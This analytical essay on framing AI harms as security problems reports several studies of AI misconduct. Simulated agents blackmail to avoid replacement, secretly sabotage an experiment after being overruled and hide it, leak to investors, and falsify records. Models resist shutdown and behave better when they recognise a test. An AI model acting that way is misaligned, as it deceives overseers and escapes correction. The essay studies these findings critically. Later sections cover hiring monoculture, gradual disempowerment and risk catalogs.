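Two later studies from Anthropic and its collaborators complicate the employee comparison. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed the blackmail to the Claude 4 models' safety training, which they found consisted mostly of ordinary chats, with few examples of a model acting on its own with software tools. Faced with the fictional company, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

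Kutasov and colleagues changed the model's training, whereas a security team would have restricted the agent's access to email. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI in a similar position declined to do wrong. The average rate of misbehavior across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

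Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score of 0% on the blackmail test. The company is evaluating its own models, and a perfect score on a known test may not carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on scenarios much like the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received broader training. This is the thumbs-up problem again, with the test score as the proxy. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of 0% does not guarantee safety.

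In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 14 newer models through new simulations, with 20 runs per model in most of them. In one simulation, an AI agent at a fictional AI laboratory objected to an experiment and its manager overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Only one of the other eleven models interfered secretly, and it did so once. Several more interfered and told the team.

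In another simulation, a founder who was closing his company asked the agent to tidy up records that showed a suspicious payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered the records in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs it noticed the fraud and refused, and in some it secretly warned the investors. Lynch and colleagues class the altered records as harmful compliance, because the model did what its user asked, and the secret warnings as agentic misalignment, because it acted against him. They think it should simply have refused, since a model that acts on a mistaken suspicion could do serious damage.

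An insider-threat team would correctly record the warning to the investors as a leak, but it might miss the altered records, because an authorized user had requested the change. The person to guard against in that case was the founder, and a threat model can list him without treating the AI as an adversary. Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a popular piece of software, after he rejected its proposed code. The agent was not an insider to him, and he needed someone who could stop it from outside.

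Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios until they found failures, so the rates they report can't be used to rank the models. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of that recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

### Reading intent into a mistake

Treating a system as an adversary encourages people to explain its mistakes as plots. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers lived with the animals, wrote down their most impressive signs and seldom checked whether chance or unconscious prompting could explain them. When Terrace reviewed video recordings of the chimpanzee Nim, he found that the trainers had been giving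 him cues. Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and human-sounding language in studies of AI deception. They say they want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

A dispute about AI systems that resist being switched off shows the value of a control condition. Palisade Research, which studies risky behavior in AI, gave models a series of math problems and then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. Google DeepMind researchers rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7% of runs. When the instructions told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. When they also said that the shutdown mattered more than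 the math, it complied in all 1,000 runs, even after the researchers added that it would be wiped and replaced. Two OpenAI models also complied every time when given the clearer instructions.

The researchers concluded that the resistance was closer to an accident than to misalignment. They used "misalignment" to mean a model pursuing its own agenda, which is narrower than the meaning used here. A model that finishes its math when its user wanted it to stop still has the wrong objective, even if survival isn't one of its goals.

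One reader disputed the conclusion in the comments. They argued that a model which works out that being switched off would stop it from finishing its task is reasoning in the worrying way, and that clear instructions merely outweigh the reasoning in this case. One of the researchers replied that this was reasoning about one particular task and gave little evidence of a general drive for self-preservation. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which several still sometimes resisted shutdown and small changes in wording made a large difference.

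Similar disagreements are likely to recur. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which AI models acted to protect other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested the models might be copying patterns in human writing, where people protect those they care about, but also raised the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity". The reported evidence fits either explanation.

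The choice of explanation affects who can fix the problem. A security team that attributed the shutdown results to a survival instinct would protect the switch, which would be sensible whatever the cause. But in DeepMind's version, the person who wrote the instructions could fix the behavior by adding a few words, and investigators looking only for a hostile motive might never have tried that.

### Goal-directed misbehavior and plain error

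*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to sort failures without guessing at motives. It splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Here bias means being wrong in the same direction every time, not unfairness between groups, and variance means being wrong in different ways. Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. A model that answers 3 every time has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its average squared error is 9. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has no bias, because its answers average to 0, but its variance is 9, so its error is also 9. The paper likens errors made up mostly of bias to misalignment, in which a system consistently pursues the wrong objective, and errors made up mostly of variance to industrial accidents. In an artificial environment, variance came to make up most of the error as models got larger. If that also held for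 real systems, treating the system as an attacker would become less useful as models grew, because an attacker who does something different each time is hard to plan against and rarely achieves much, but a result from an artificial environment is only weak evidence that it does hold.

For security purposes, whether a system changes its behavior to get around an obstacle is a better test of an adversary than whether it behaves consistently. An agent that turns to blackmail when it learns it will be replaced passes that test, at least in the simulation. The chatbot that calls a user's bad business plan brilliant and the hiring model that selects too few women are wrong in the same direction every day, but neither would look for another route if somebody blocked the first.

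When a system does work around obstacles, treating it as an attacker is useful. A company can limit which accounts an agent can reach without knowing whether the agent has a goal, is acting out a story or has misread its instructions. Some AI developers and government institutes, including AISI in its alignment work, now plan for the model itself as a possible adversary.

The same advice does very little about flattery, because a chatbot can flatter users without access to email, files or the internet. Restricting it can limit who hears the bad advice, but the company also needs a better measure of a good answer than the thumbs-up. Lin and colleagues therefore class misaligned objectives as a safety problem. They note that such a fault can also become a security problem when it makes a system too trusting, and so easier for an outsider to manipulate.

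Even when an agent behaves like a bad employee, the security team at the company using it meets only some of the tests of ownership. It can look for misbehavior, take reports and cut off the agent's access. But retraining is what brought the blackmail rates down, and the team usually can't retrain the model, so the lasting fix depends on the developer. With flattery, even reporting is a problem, because the users who could report it are the ones clicking thumbs-up.

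## Structural harms, where nobody attacks and nothing malfunctions

In cases of structural harm, every company involved may obey the law and every AI system may do what its buyer specified, yet the combined results hurt people. When an AI agent blackmails someone or a chatbot flatters its users, a developer could at least retrain the faulty system, but structural harm involves no faulty system to retrain. A security team at any one of the companies would find nothing to report, and neither would a safety engineer who checked the systems one at a time.

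### When many employers buy the same screening software

Suppose half the employers in town buy the same hiring model. It treats men and women alike but gives low scores to people who do badly on timed puzzles. Each employer misses a few good workers and may never notice, but someone who is slow at puzzles loses the chance at half the jobs in town.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, call this situation, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a farm that plants a single crop can lose all of it to one pest. The feared result is outcome homogenization, in which a person gets the same answer from every decision-maker. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that this can also happen without software, because hiring managers who share a prejudice will reject the same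 people.

Monoculture is common because few organizations can afford to build their own systems, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023). By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue.

The best measurements come from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from another vendor, pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from random people in its database, then used it to decide whether to recommend each applicant. It didn't recommend about 42% of applications, which the researchers treat as rejections because a human was unlikely to look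 further.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. If each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, about 3% would have been (0.42⁴). Of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected for all ten, compared with about one in 6,000 by the same rough calculation. Bommasani and colleagues did the comparison more carefully, using each position's actual rejection rate. For every number of applications, they found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than chance predicts.

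In 42 cases, a company used exactly the same model as another company, but very few people applied to both. Most of the effect came from different models using the same data. pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so a model that weighted them in roughly the same way as the previous one was likely to produce the same outcome.

Some of the excess may have a more innocent cause, since employers who judged people separately would still agree about a candidate who was bad at most jobs. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were. They did find that rejections were close to independent in an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American firms. But the economists had designed those résumés to be about equally appealing, so employers had little difference in quality to agree on. The data therefore show that the same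 people were rejected repeatedly, but not how many of them the models had misjudged.

Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Each applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, but would have had to apply widely to find them. To get the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, a person needed about 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

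### The case that monoculture does little harm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that a shared algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one, whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. An employer whose first choice has taken another job hires the next person on the list, so an applicant rejected by one employer won't necessarily be rejected by the rest.

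They also doubt that monoculture makes any particular person more likely to lose out. Suppose three people compete for two jobs, and nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. With one shared ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given person comes last and gets no job in two of them. With a separate ranking for each employer, there are 36 combinations, and that person gets no job in 12. The chance of getting no job is one in three either way. They add that a single algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination than ninety that interact.

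Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that separate algorithms can catch one another's mistakes. If five employers share an algorithm that undervalues a good candidate 10% of the time, all five miss her 10% of the time. If they use five such algorithms with unrelated errors, all five miss her in about one case in 100,000. Employers could get much the same benefit by combining the five algorithms into one, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

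Their argument shows that monoculture needn't raise unemployment, as some critics had implied it would. But a person the shared algorithm undervalues is likely to be near the bottom of the list again next year, and it is little comfort to her that somebody else got the job. Whether that is unfair when the algorithm is accurate overall is a moral question that can't be answered with hiring data.

### Who owns a rejection that happens everywhere

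Nobody can own this failure until somebody looks for it. An employer sees only its own applicants. The vendor, pymetrics, sees all of them and did look for racial gaps, but its published analysis pooled all the jobs. Its models recommended 52.5% of Black applications and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. Under the usual American rule of thumb, only a ratio below 0.8 needs an explanation. The invented company that selects 45% of women and 50% of men also has a ratio of 0.90 and would pass. When Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each job separately, about 11% of positions had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and 26% of Black applications went to those positions.

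Agencies look for that kind of gap, but not for total rejection. American agencies collect workforce statistics from large employers, but the figures are aggregated and anonymous, so nobody can use them to follow one applicant from company to company. Outside researchers could do so only because pymetrics gave them the data.

Structural harms are also hard to report. Hedden and Raghavan retell the story of Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly turned down for jobs before he learned that all the firms used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for signs of a mental health condition. Most people in his position will never find out, so they can't report it.

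An employer that changes vendors helps its own applicants a little but does not change the rest of the market. The vendor could make its models more varied, but customers pay for models fitted to their own staff, not for variety. The philosopher Kathleen Creel has proposed that firms add some randomness to their screening, which many of them would have to agree to do.

Finally, nobody has to answer for it. Discrimination law covers traits such as race, sex and age, and a man whom every model rejects for the way he plays a game may have no claim under it. Each employer can truthfully say it rejected him only once. The vendor comes closest to owning the problem, since it can see the pattern and change the models, but it loses little by leaving them unchanged.

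### The gradual disempowerment argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of reasoning to whole societies. They start by observing that economies, cultures and governments mostly give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly. They call this "alignment", a word usually used for AI systems.

People keep institutions aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think most of this alignment is unintended and happens because institutions need people. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and you have money for it because somebody needs your work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far. Even a dictator needs human guards, who might refuse an order.

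If AI does this work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Strikes lose their force, wages shrink as a share of income, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. AI would also be better at acting on harmful incentives that already exist, such as the incentive to make entertainment more addictive.

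In the next step of the argument, each institution's decline worsens the others'. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against rules that would stop them. The argument ends with people unable to influence what happens to them, and possibly unable to afford land, energy and food, because AI systems outbid them. This could happen without any AI system plotting it, because each company and government follows its own interests, and those that refuse lose out to those that don't.

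One objection is that people would notice and use the government to protect themselves, for example by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. This seems right about the danger, but it shows only that redistribution would make people rely more on democratic institutions, not that those institutions would fail. Many states already pay pensions to retired people, who still vote.

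*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their power. The argument depends heavily on this assumption because it requires AI to replace people in almost every role. If progress stalled while employers, armies and tax offices still needed large numbers of people, those people would keep some leverage.

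In May 2026, unemployment in the United States was below 5% and economic growth was about average. These figures fit the view that AI is changing the economy slowly, but they also fit the account of Kulveit and colleagues, whose simplified model has wages rising for a while and collapsing only as automation nears completion. They propose better indicators, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation. The mechanism they describe is plausible, but its rate will remain unmeasured until somebody collects this data.

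Gradual disempowerment does worse than monoculture on the tests of ownership. Nobody is measuring it, and there is no single event to report. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar risk as unintentional and spread over many actors, and concludes that most of the work would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. That is a job for governments, but the fourth test requires somebody with power over the owner, and in this scenario voters are losing their power over governments. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

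### What the economics of security can offer

Security specialists have a good answer to the charge that they think only about attackers. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, argued that incentives were becoming as important as technical design in making systems dependable. Systems tend to fail when the people guarding them don't bear the full cost of failure. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the decision an externality. Total rejection is one, because neither the employers nor the vendor bears the cost of the applicant's months without work.

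The standard example is cash-machine fraud. According to a blog post also called *The economics of information security* (2007), British rules made customers bear the losses, while American rules made the banks bear them. American banks therefore had much more reason than British banks to secure their machines, until Britain reversed its position. Moving the liability changed the behavior of the banks, which could fix the problem, without regulators having to tell them how.

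This idea carries over well when one party controls most of the harm. A lawmaker who made the hiring vendor liable for large unexplained gaps between groups would give it a reason to check every job separately. Liability works less well for total rejection. A stolen withdrawal is a known amount taken from one bank on a known date, but if ten employers lawfully reject the same applicant, a court would have to decide which of them caused the loss. Gradual disempowerment might have thousands of contributors, with nobody able to say what would have happened without them.

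Disclosure rules are more promising because they don't require anyone to assign blame. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data, and that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, which strengthens the case for requiring disclosure by law.

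But disclosure can also go wrong. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes the paper's complaint that some evaluation schemes were so badly managed that approved products were less secure than random ones. Similarly, if an audit of hiring software pools every employer's applicants, as New York City's guidance appears to allow, it could approve a vendor whose individual models discriminate.

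The reply shows that security researchers have studied failures caused by bad incentives, but their remedies are ordinary economics and law, which legislators and courts apply. A company's security team can't make its employer liable. The reply is therefore a stronger reason to hire economists to work on structural harm than to give that work to security departments.

### Strengthening the institutions that already exist

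Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that structural harms matter more than the catastrophes that worry many AI safety researchers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list entrenched discrimination, job losses, inequality, the decline of the free press and mass surveillance, among others. They attribute these harms to people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests, with AI amplifying existing instabilities. They consider such risks very serious but, in contrast to Kulveit and colleagues, unlikely to be existential.

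If AI amplifies old problems, it makes sense to strengthen the bodies that already deal with them. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and adapt without losing what matters. It includes protecting the press and fair labor markets, early-warning systems, reporting requirements, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. Much of this would be worth doing even if their view of AI turned out to be wrong. They favor resilience over predicting every risk in advance, which they consider impractical for AI. They also think liability has limits because the cause of a harm is often uncertain.

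Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for resilience comes from problems with attackers. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) recounts how computer worms once caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report vulnerabilities, testing software automatically and getting better at issuing patches, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. This was a success, but software companies had customers who could see when a worm had hit them. No such visible event marks a decline in local news or a job market that keeps rejecting the same people, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't offer a comparable case of resilience working against harms like these.

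Resilience also divides ownership. One agency might gather data on hiring, another might enforce discrimination law, and a legislature might fund both, with none of them responsible for the overall result. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the approach needs many bodies to cooperate and that the United States government is not known for doing this well. They call its record on resilience underwhelming. Even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research, where they and their opponents agree, they had seen no concrete federal action by May 2026.

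## What security and risk frameworks list and leave out

Companies often start from an existing list when they assess what could go wrong with an AI system, and their staff may never look for a failure that isn't on it. Security organizations, governments and AI developers have all published such lists, and most are short or orderly enough to check entry by entry for failures that need no attacker.

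The entries in each list can be sorted by whether the harm could happen when everyone involved means well. This shows what a list was meant to cover, but not how often the harms happen or whether readers act on the list.

### Two catalogs of attacks

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of the ways adversaries attack AI systems. Its main entries are techniques, such as poisoning a model's training data. ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and 84 and 56 by November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. According to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026), a project with 16 companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and widened the catalog's coverage of AI agents.

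Every technique in ATLAS is something an adversary does, so none of them passes the test. MITRE also grades techniques by evidence, and "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research setting. The catalog can therefore include attacks that nobody has tried outside a laboratory, but it excludes accidents, however common. The 16 companies include a hospital chain and several banks, which presumably have other staff who handle wrong diagnoses and unfair loans.

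*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy AI 100-2, also covers only attacks. It indexes 23 kinds under five headings: availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and the supply chain. It explicitly excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, "such as inaccuracy". One of the 23 is called "misaligned outputs", but it is listed under attacks on integrity, so it refers to something an attacker causes.

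In the hiring example, both catalogs cover the contractor with a grudge, under data poisoning, but neither covers the ordinary hiring records that produce the same gap between men and women. The omission was deliberate. Vassilev also sat on the expert board that reviewed a list of risks from AI agents, and that list includes failures with no attacker.

### OWASP's two lists

The list that Vassilev reviewed comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit best known for its ranking of security risks in web applications. OWASP now publishes one top ten for applications built on large language models (LLMs), whose third edition came out in August 2026, and another for agents, first published in December 2025. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, explains that the LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic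 list treats it as an actor with tools and memory.

| List | Entries | Need an attacker | Arguable | Need no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM applications (August 2026) | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 (sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, misinformation) |
| OWASP, agentic applications (December 2025) | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 (cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation, rogue agents) |
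| MITRE ATLAS (November 2025) | 140 | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| NIST AI 100-2 (March 2025) | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

The ATLAS figure adds techniques and sub-techniques together. The OWASP counts rest on judgment, and another reader might move an entry or two.

Sensitive information disclosure needs no attacker because it typically begins with an accident. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes users mistakenly entering confidential data, which a model later reveals to other people. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, from HackerDNA, a company that trains security testers, gives a more mundane example, in which someone connects a search tool to a shared drive containing files that should never have been there.

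Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. The previous edition of OWASP's entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, applies the definition "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction" and includes badly written but harmless prompts among the causes. Its example is an assistant that summarizes a user's email through a plug-in that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email that tricks the assistant into forwarding private information. OWASP recommends giving the assistant read-only access or making the user press "send" on every message. Either precaution would work just as well if the assistant misread an innocent email.

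*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes cascading failures, in which false signals spread through automated systems with growing effect, and human-agent trust exploitation, in which polished explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions. It also includes rogue agents, which show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, an attacker may start an agent on this course, but the agent is rogue because of how it behaves afterward. The patterns PointGuard AI lists include reward hacking, also called specification gaming.

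The arguable entries are worded to allow for cases without an attacker, but they mostly concern attacks. OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers any input, including a legitimate user's, that changes a model's behavior in ways the developer didn't intend, but most of the advice is about attackers who plant instructions. OWASP describes unbounded consumption, or running up huge computing bills, mainly as something an attacker does, though an agent stuck in a loop could do it without one. Improper output handling, in which software acts on a model's output without checking it, is similar. On the agentic list, tool misuse and identity abuse describe agents that exceed their role, whether or not someone makes them do so.

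The security profession's most widely read lists on AI are no longer purely about attackers. OWASP (2026) quotes Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, saying that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled". This supports the argument that security can widen its methods. But security has widened them most for systems that can take actions, because it can then use the familiar remedy of limiting what a system can reach.

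### When the vote and the records disagreed

The 2026 LLM list also provides a small test of what security specialists overlook. Earlier editions relied on expert judgment, but for this one, according to Invicti, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The expert vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

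Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident records, the widest disagreement on the list. It rose only from ninth place to seventh because the vote counted for 75% of the score and the records for 25%. A hypothetical risk ranked ninth in the vote and first in the records would score 7 (0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1), compared with 5 under equal weights.

By contrast, voters ranked prompt injection first, although the records alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to block prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. This is plausible, but the same reasoning could explain away almost any mismatch between what voters fear and what the records show.

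Critics of attacker-centered thinking can fairly cite the misinformation result, since specialists ranked a failure with no attacker well below its rank in the records. Invicti's explanation is that the specialists were still picturing a person reading a chatbot's answer, although model output now triggers actions in other software. The voters may instead have known that models make things up and considered it somebody else's job. We can't tell from the vote which explanation is right. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and the vote and the records agreed closely on it, so the same specialists do take accidents seriously when an AI system can delete files or send email.

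The incidents come from a vulnerability database, where people report problems they think of as vulnerabilities. That makes misinformation's high ranking more surprising. It also means the records would rarely include a model that selects too few women.

### Where bias appears on the security lists

None of the twenty OWASP entries is about unequal treatment. Bias comes up, but as a cause or effect of other problems. OWASP says prompt injection can lead to biased output, and its 2025 summary of data poisoning describes people manipulating data to introduce "vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases". It also lists biased data as a cause of misinformation.

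A security team could reasonably classify the hiring gap as misinformation, because a low score for a qualified woman is incorrect information that looks credible enough to act on. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends basing outputs on authoritative sources and having the model verify claims before it acts. Those remedies don't suit this case, because the hiring model's authoritative source is the company's own past decisions, from which it learned to prefer men.

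OWASP's entry on excessive agency is more useful. It advises requiring human approval for high-impact actions, so if software rejects applicants automatically, a recruiter would have to approve each rejection. But a recruiter who approves rejections one at a time still won't see the gap.

### Catalogs that start from harm

The broadest collection is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI risk repository* that it holds 1,725 risks taken from 74 existing lists. The team classifies each risk by subject and by cause. For cause, they record whether a human or an AI system brought the risk about, whether this was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

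MIT Sloan reported that an early edition of the collection classed 35% of risks as intentional and 37% as unintentional, leaving 28% in neither category. It attributed 51% to AI systems and 34% to humans. The collection has grown since, so the current shares may differ.

The 35% of risks classified as intentional can include risks without an attacker. MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. An AI agent that blackmails an engineer to avoid replacement could count as intentional, with the AI as the cause. So could a company that erodes people's privacy because its product requires it. Unless many of the unclassified risks involve attackers, the share with an attacker is probably below 35%, and most of the AI risks researchers have documented would exist without attackers.

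The repository handles the two versions of the hiring model well. It would class the contractor's doctored records as an intentional risk caused by a human, and the ordinary records as an unintentional one. Both would be listed under discrimination, so anyone looking up that subject would find them together. MIT Sloan gives a similar pair of examples, an AI system deliberately trained on toxic content and one that produces toxic content by accident. But the percentages show how often authors mention a risk, so a widely discussed risk may fill many rows without being common in practice.

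The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Only malicious use requires someone who means harm. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of control over AI systems, and systemic risks include effects on jobs. These categories resemble the misuse, accidents and structure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished in 2019, so structural harm now has a regular place in a report that an international group of experts writes for governments.

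NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, fits the hiring gap best because it lists fairness separately from security. It also asks organizations to document who is responsible for managing AI risks, which none of the attack catalogs do. However, the framework is voluntary, and companies that follow it decide for themselves whom to name. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

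### What developers track in their most capable models

The companies that build the most advanced models also publish frontier safety frameworks. In these, a developer names dangerous abilities a future model might have, sets thresholds, and says what precautions it will take if a model reaches those thresholds.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The April 2025 version tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The first two mainly concern people who would use a model to attack others. The concern with self-improvement is that AI research will speed up faster than anyone can control it, which could happen without an attacker. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to its usage policies. It also named research categories,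 which it would study without the full set of thresholds. Most of these concern the model's own conduct, such as "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test.

Google DeepMind took a different approach to persuasion, adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It also extended the framework's misalignment sections to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. Anthropic's policy in 2025 set thresholds for help with weapons and for automating AI research. Meta's February 2025 framework was the most attacker-centered of the four, covering only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

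By 2025, three of these four companies were planning for at least one danger that needs no human attacker. The frameworks leave out discrimination, wrong medical advice and lost jobs, more because of how severe a harm must be to count than because of a focus on attackers. OpenAI limited its framework to severe harm, on the scale of thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A hiring model that discriminates against 5,000 women would fall below that threshold, whatever the cause. Critics who blame the security mindset for such omissions should put some of the blame on the threshold, which a safety engineer might have chosen as readily as a security team.

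### From an entry on a list to an owner

OWASP's 2026 LLM list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This helps companies that must follow several frameworks. But the appendix covers only the parts of the NIST framework that correspond to OWASP's ten risks, and none of those risks is about fairness. A company that relies on the appendix could truthfully report that it had checked its security work against the NIST framework and still have nobody comparing selection rates across groups.

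Even a listed failure can lack an owner. Invicti imagines a programming assistant that invents a vulnerability and files an urgent report about it, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. OWASP lists this as misinformation, but OWASP is a community of volunteers and sponsors that writes guidance and has no authority over the assistant. The company's security team can require somebody to confirm a report before it becomes urgent, but as with misbehaving agents, a lasting fix usually depends on the model's developer. The engineer can complain to either of them, but the contract and the law, not OWASP's ranking, determine whether the developer has to act.

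## What the British and American AI institutes kept and dropped

Volunteer groups such as OWASP can only advise, but a government can pay people to look for failures and can pass laws to get them fixed. In 2023 the British and American governments each announced an institute to study the most advanced AI systems. Both governments dropped "safety" from their institute's name in 2025. The British change drew complaints at once, because the minister responsible also said the institute would not focus on bias.

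### What the British institute promised in 2023

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 2 November 2023, at the close of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government said in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists four areas for early evaluations, only two of which mainly concern attackers.

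| Area in 2023 | Examples | Needs an attacker? | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Help with weapons, cybercrime and disinformation | Yes | Kept, with a new team on criminal misuse |
| System safety and security | Ways around a model's safeguards | Mostly | Kept |
| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, resisting intervention | No | Kept |
| Societal impacts | Biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation, psychological effects | Mostly not | Bias dropped, persuasion and emotional reliance kept |

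On paper, AISI was going to look for bias. DSIT also suggested that it might help set up a process for academics and the public to report harms from AI systems already in use, which would have partly met the second test of ownership. But the paper says AISI "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would have no responsibility for decisions to release one. It could not have made developers fix problems, and it would not have been accountable for those left unfixed.

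AISI also focuses on the most advanced AI. The invented company's hiring model is ordinary software that a small vendor could build, so AISI would probably never have tested it under either of the institute's names.

### What Kyle's letter dropped and what it kept

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected AISI's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. He added that AISI would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", because his department was dealing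 with those through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant program, and its work on AI assurance.

Near the end of the letter, Kyle added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people using them, and that the country must not ignore this. So misalignment, which needs no human attacker, stayed within AISI's remit.

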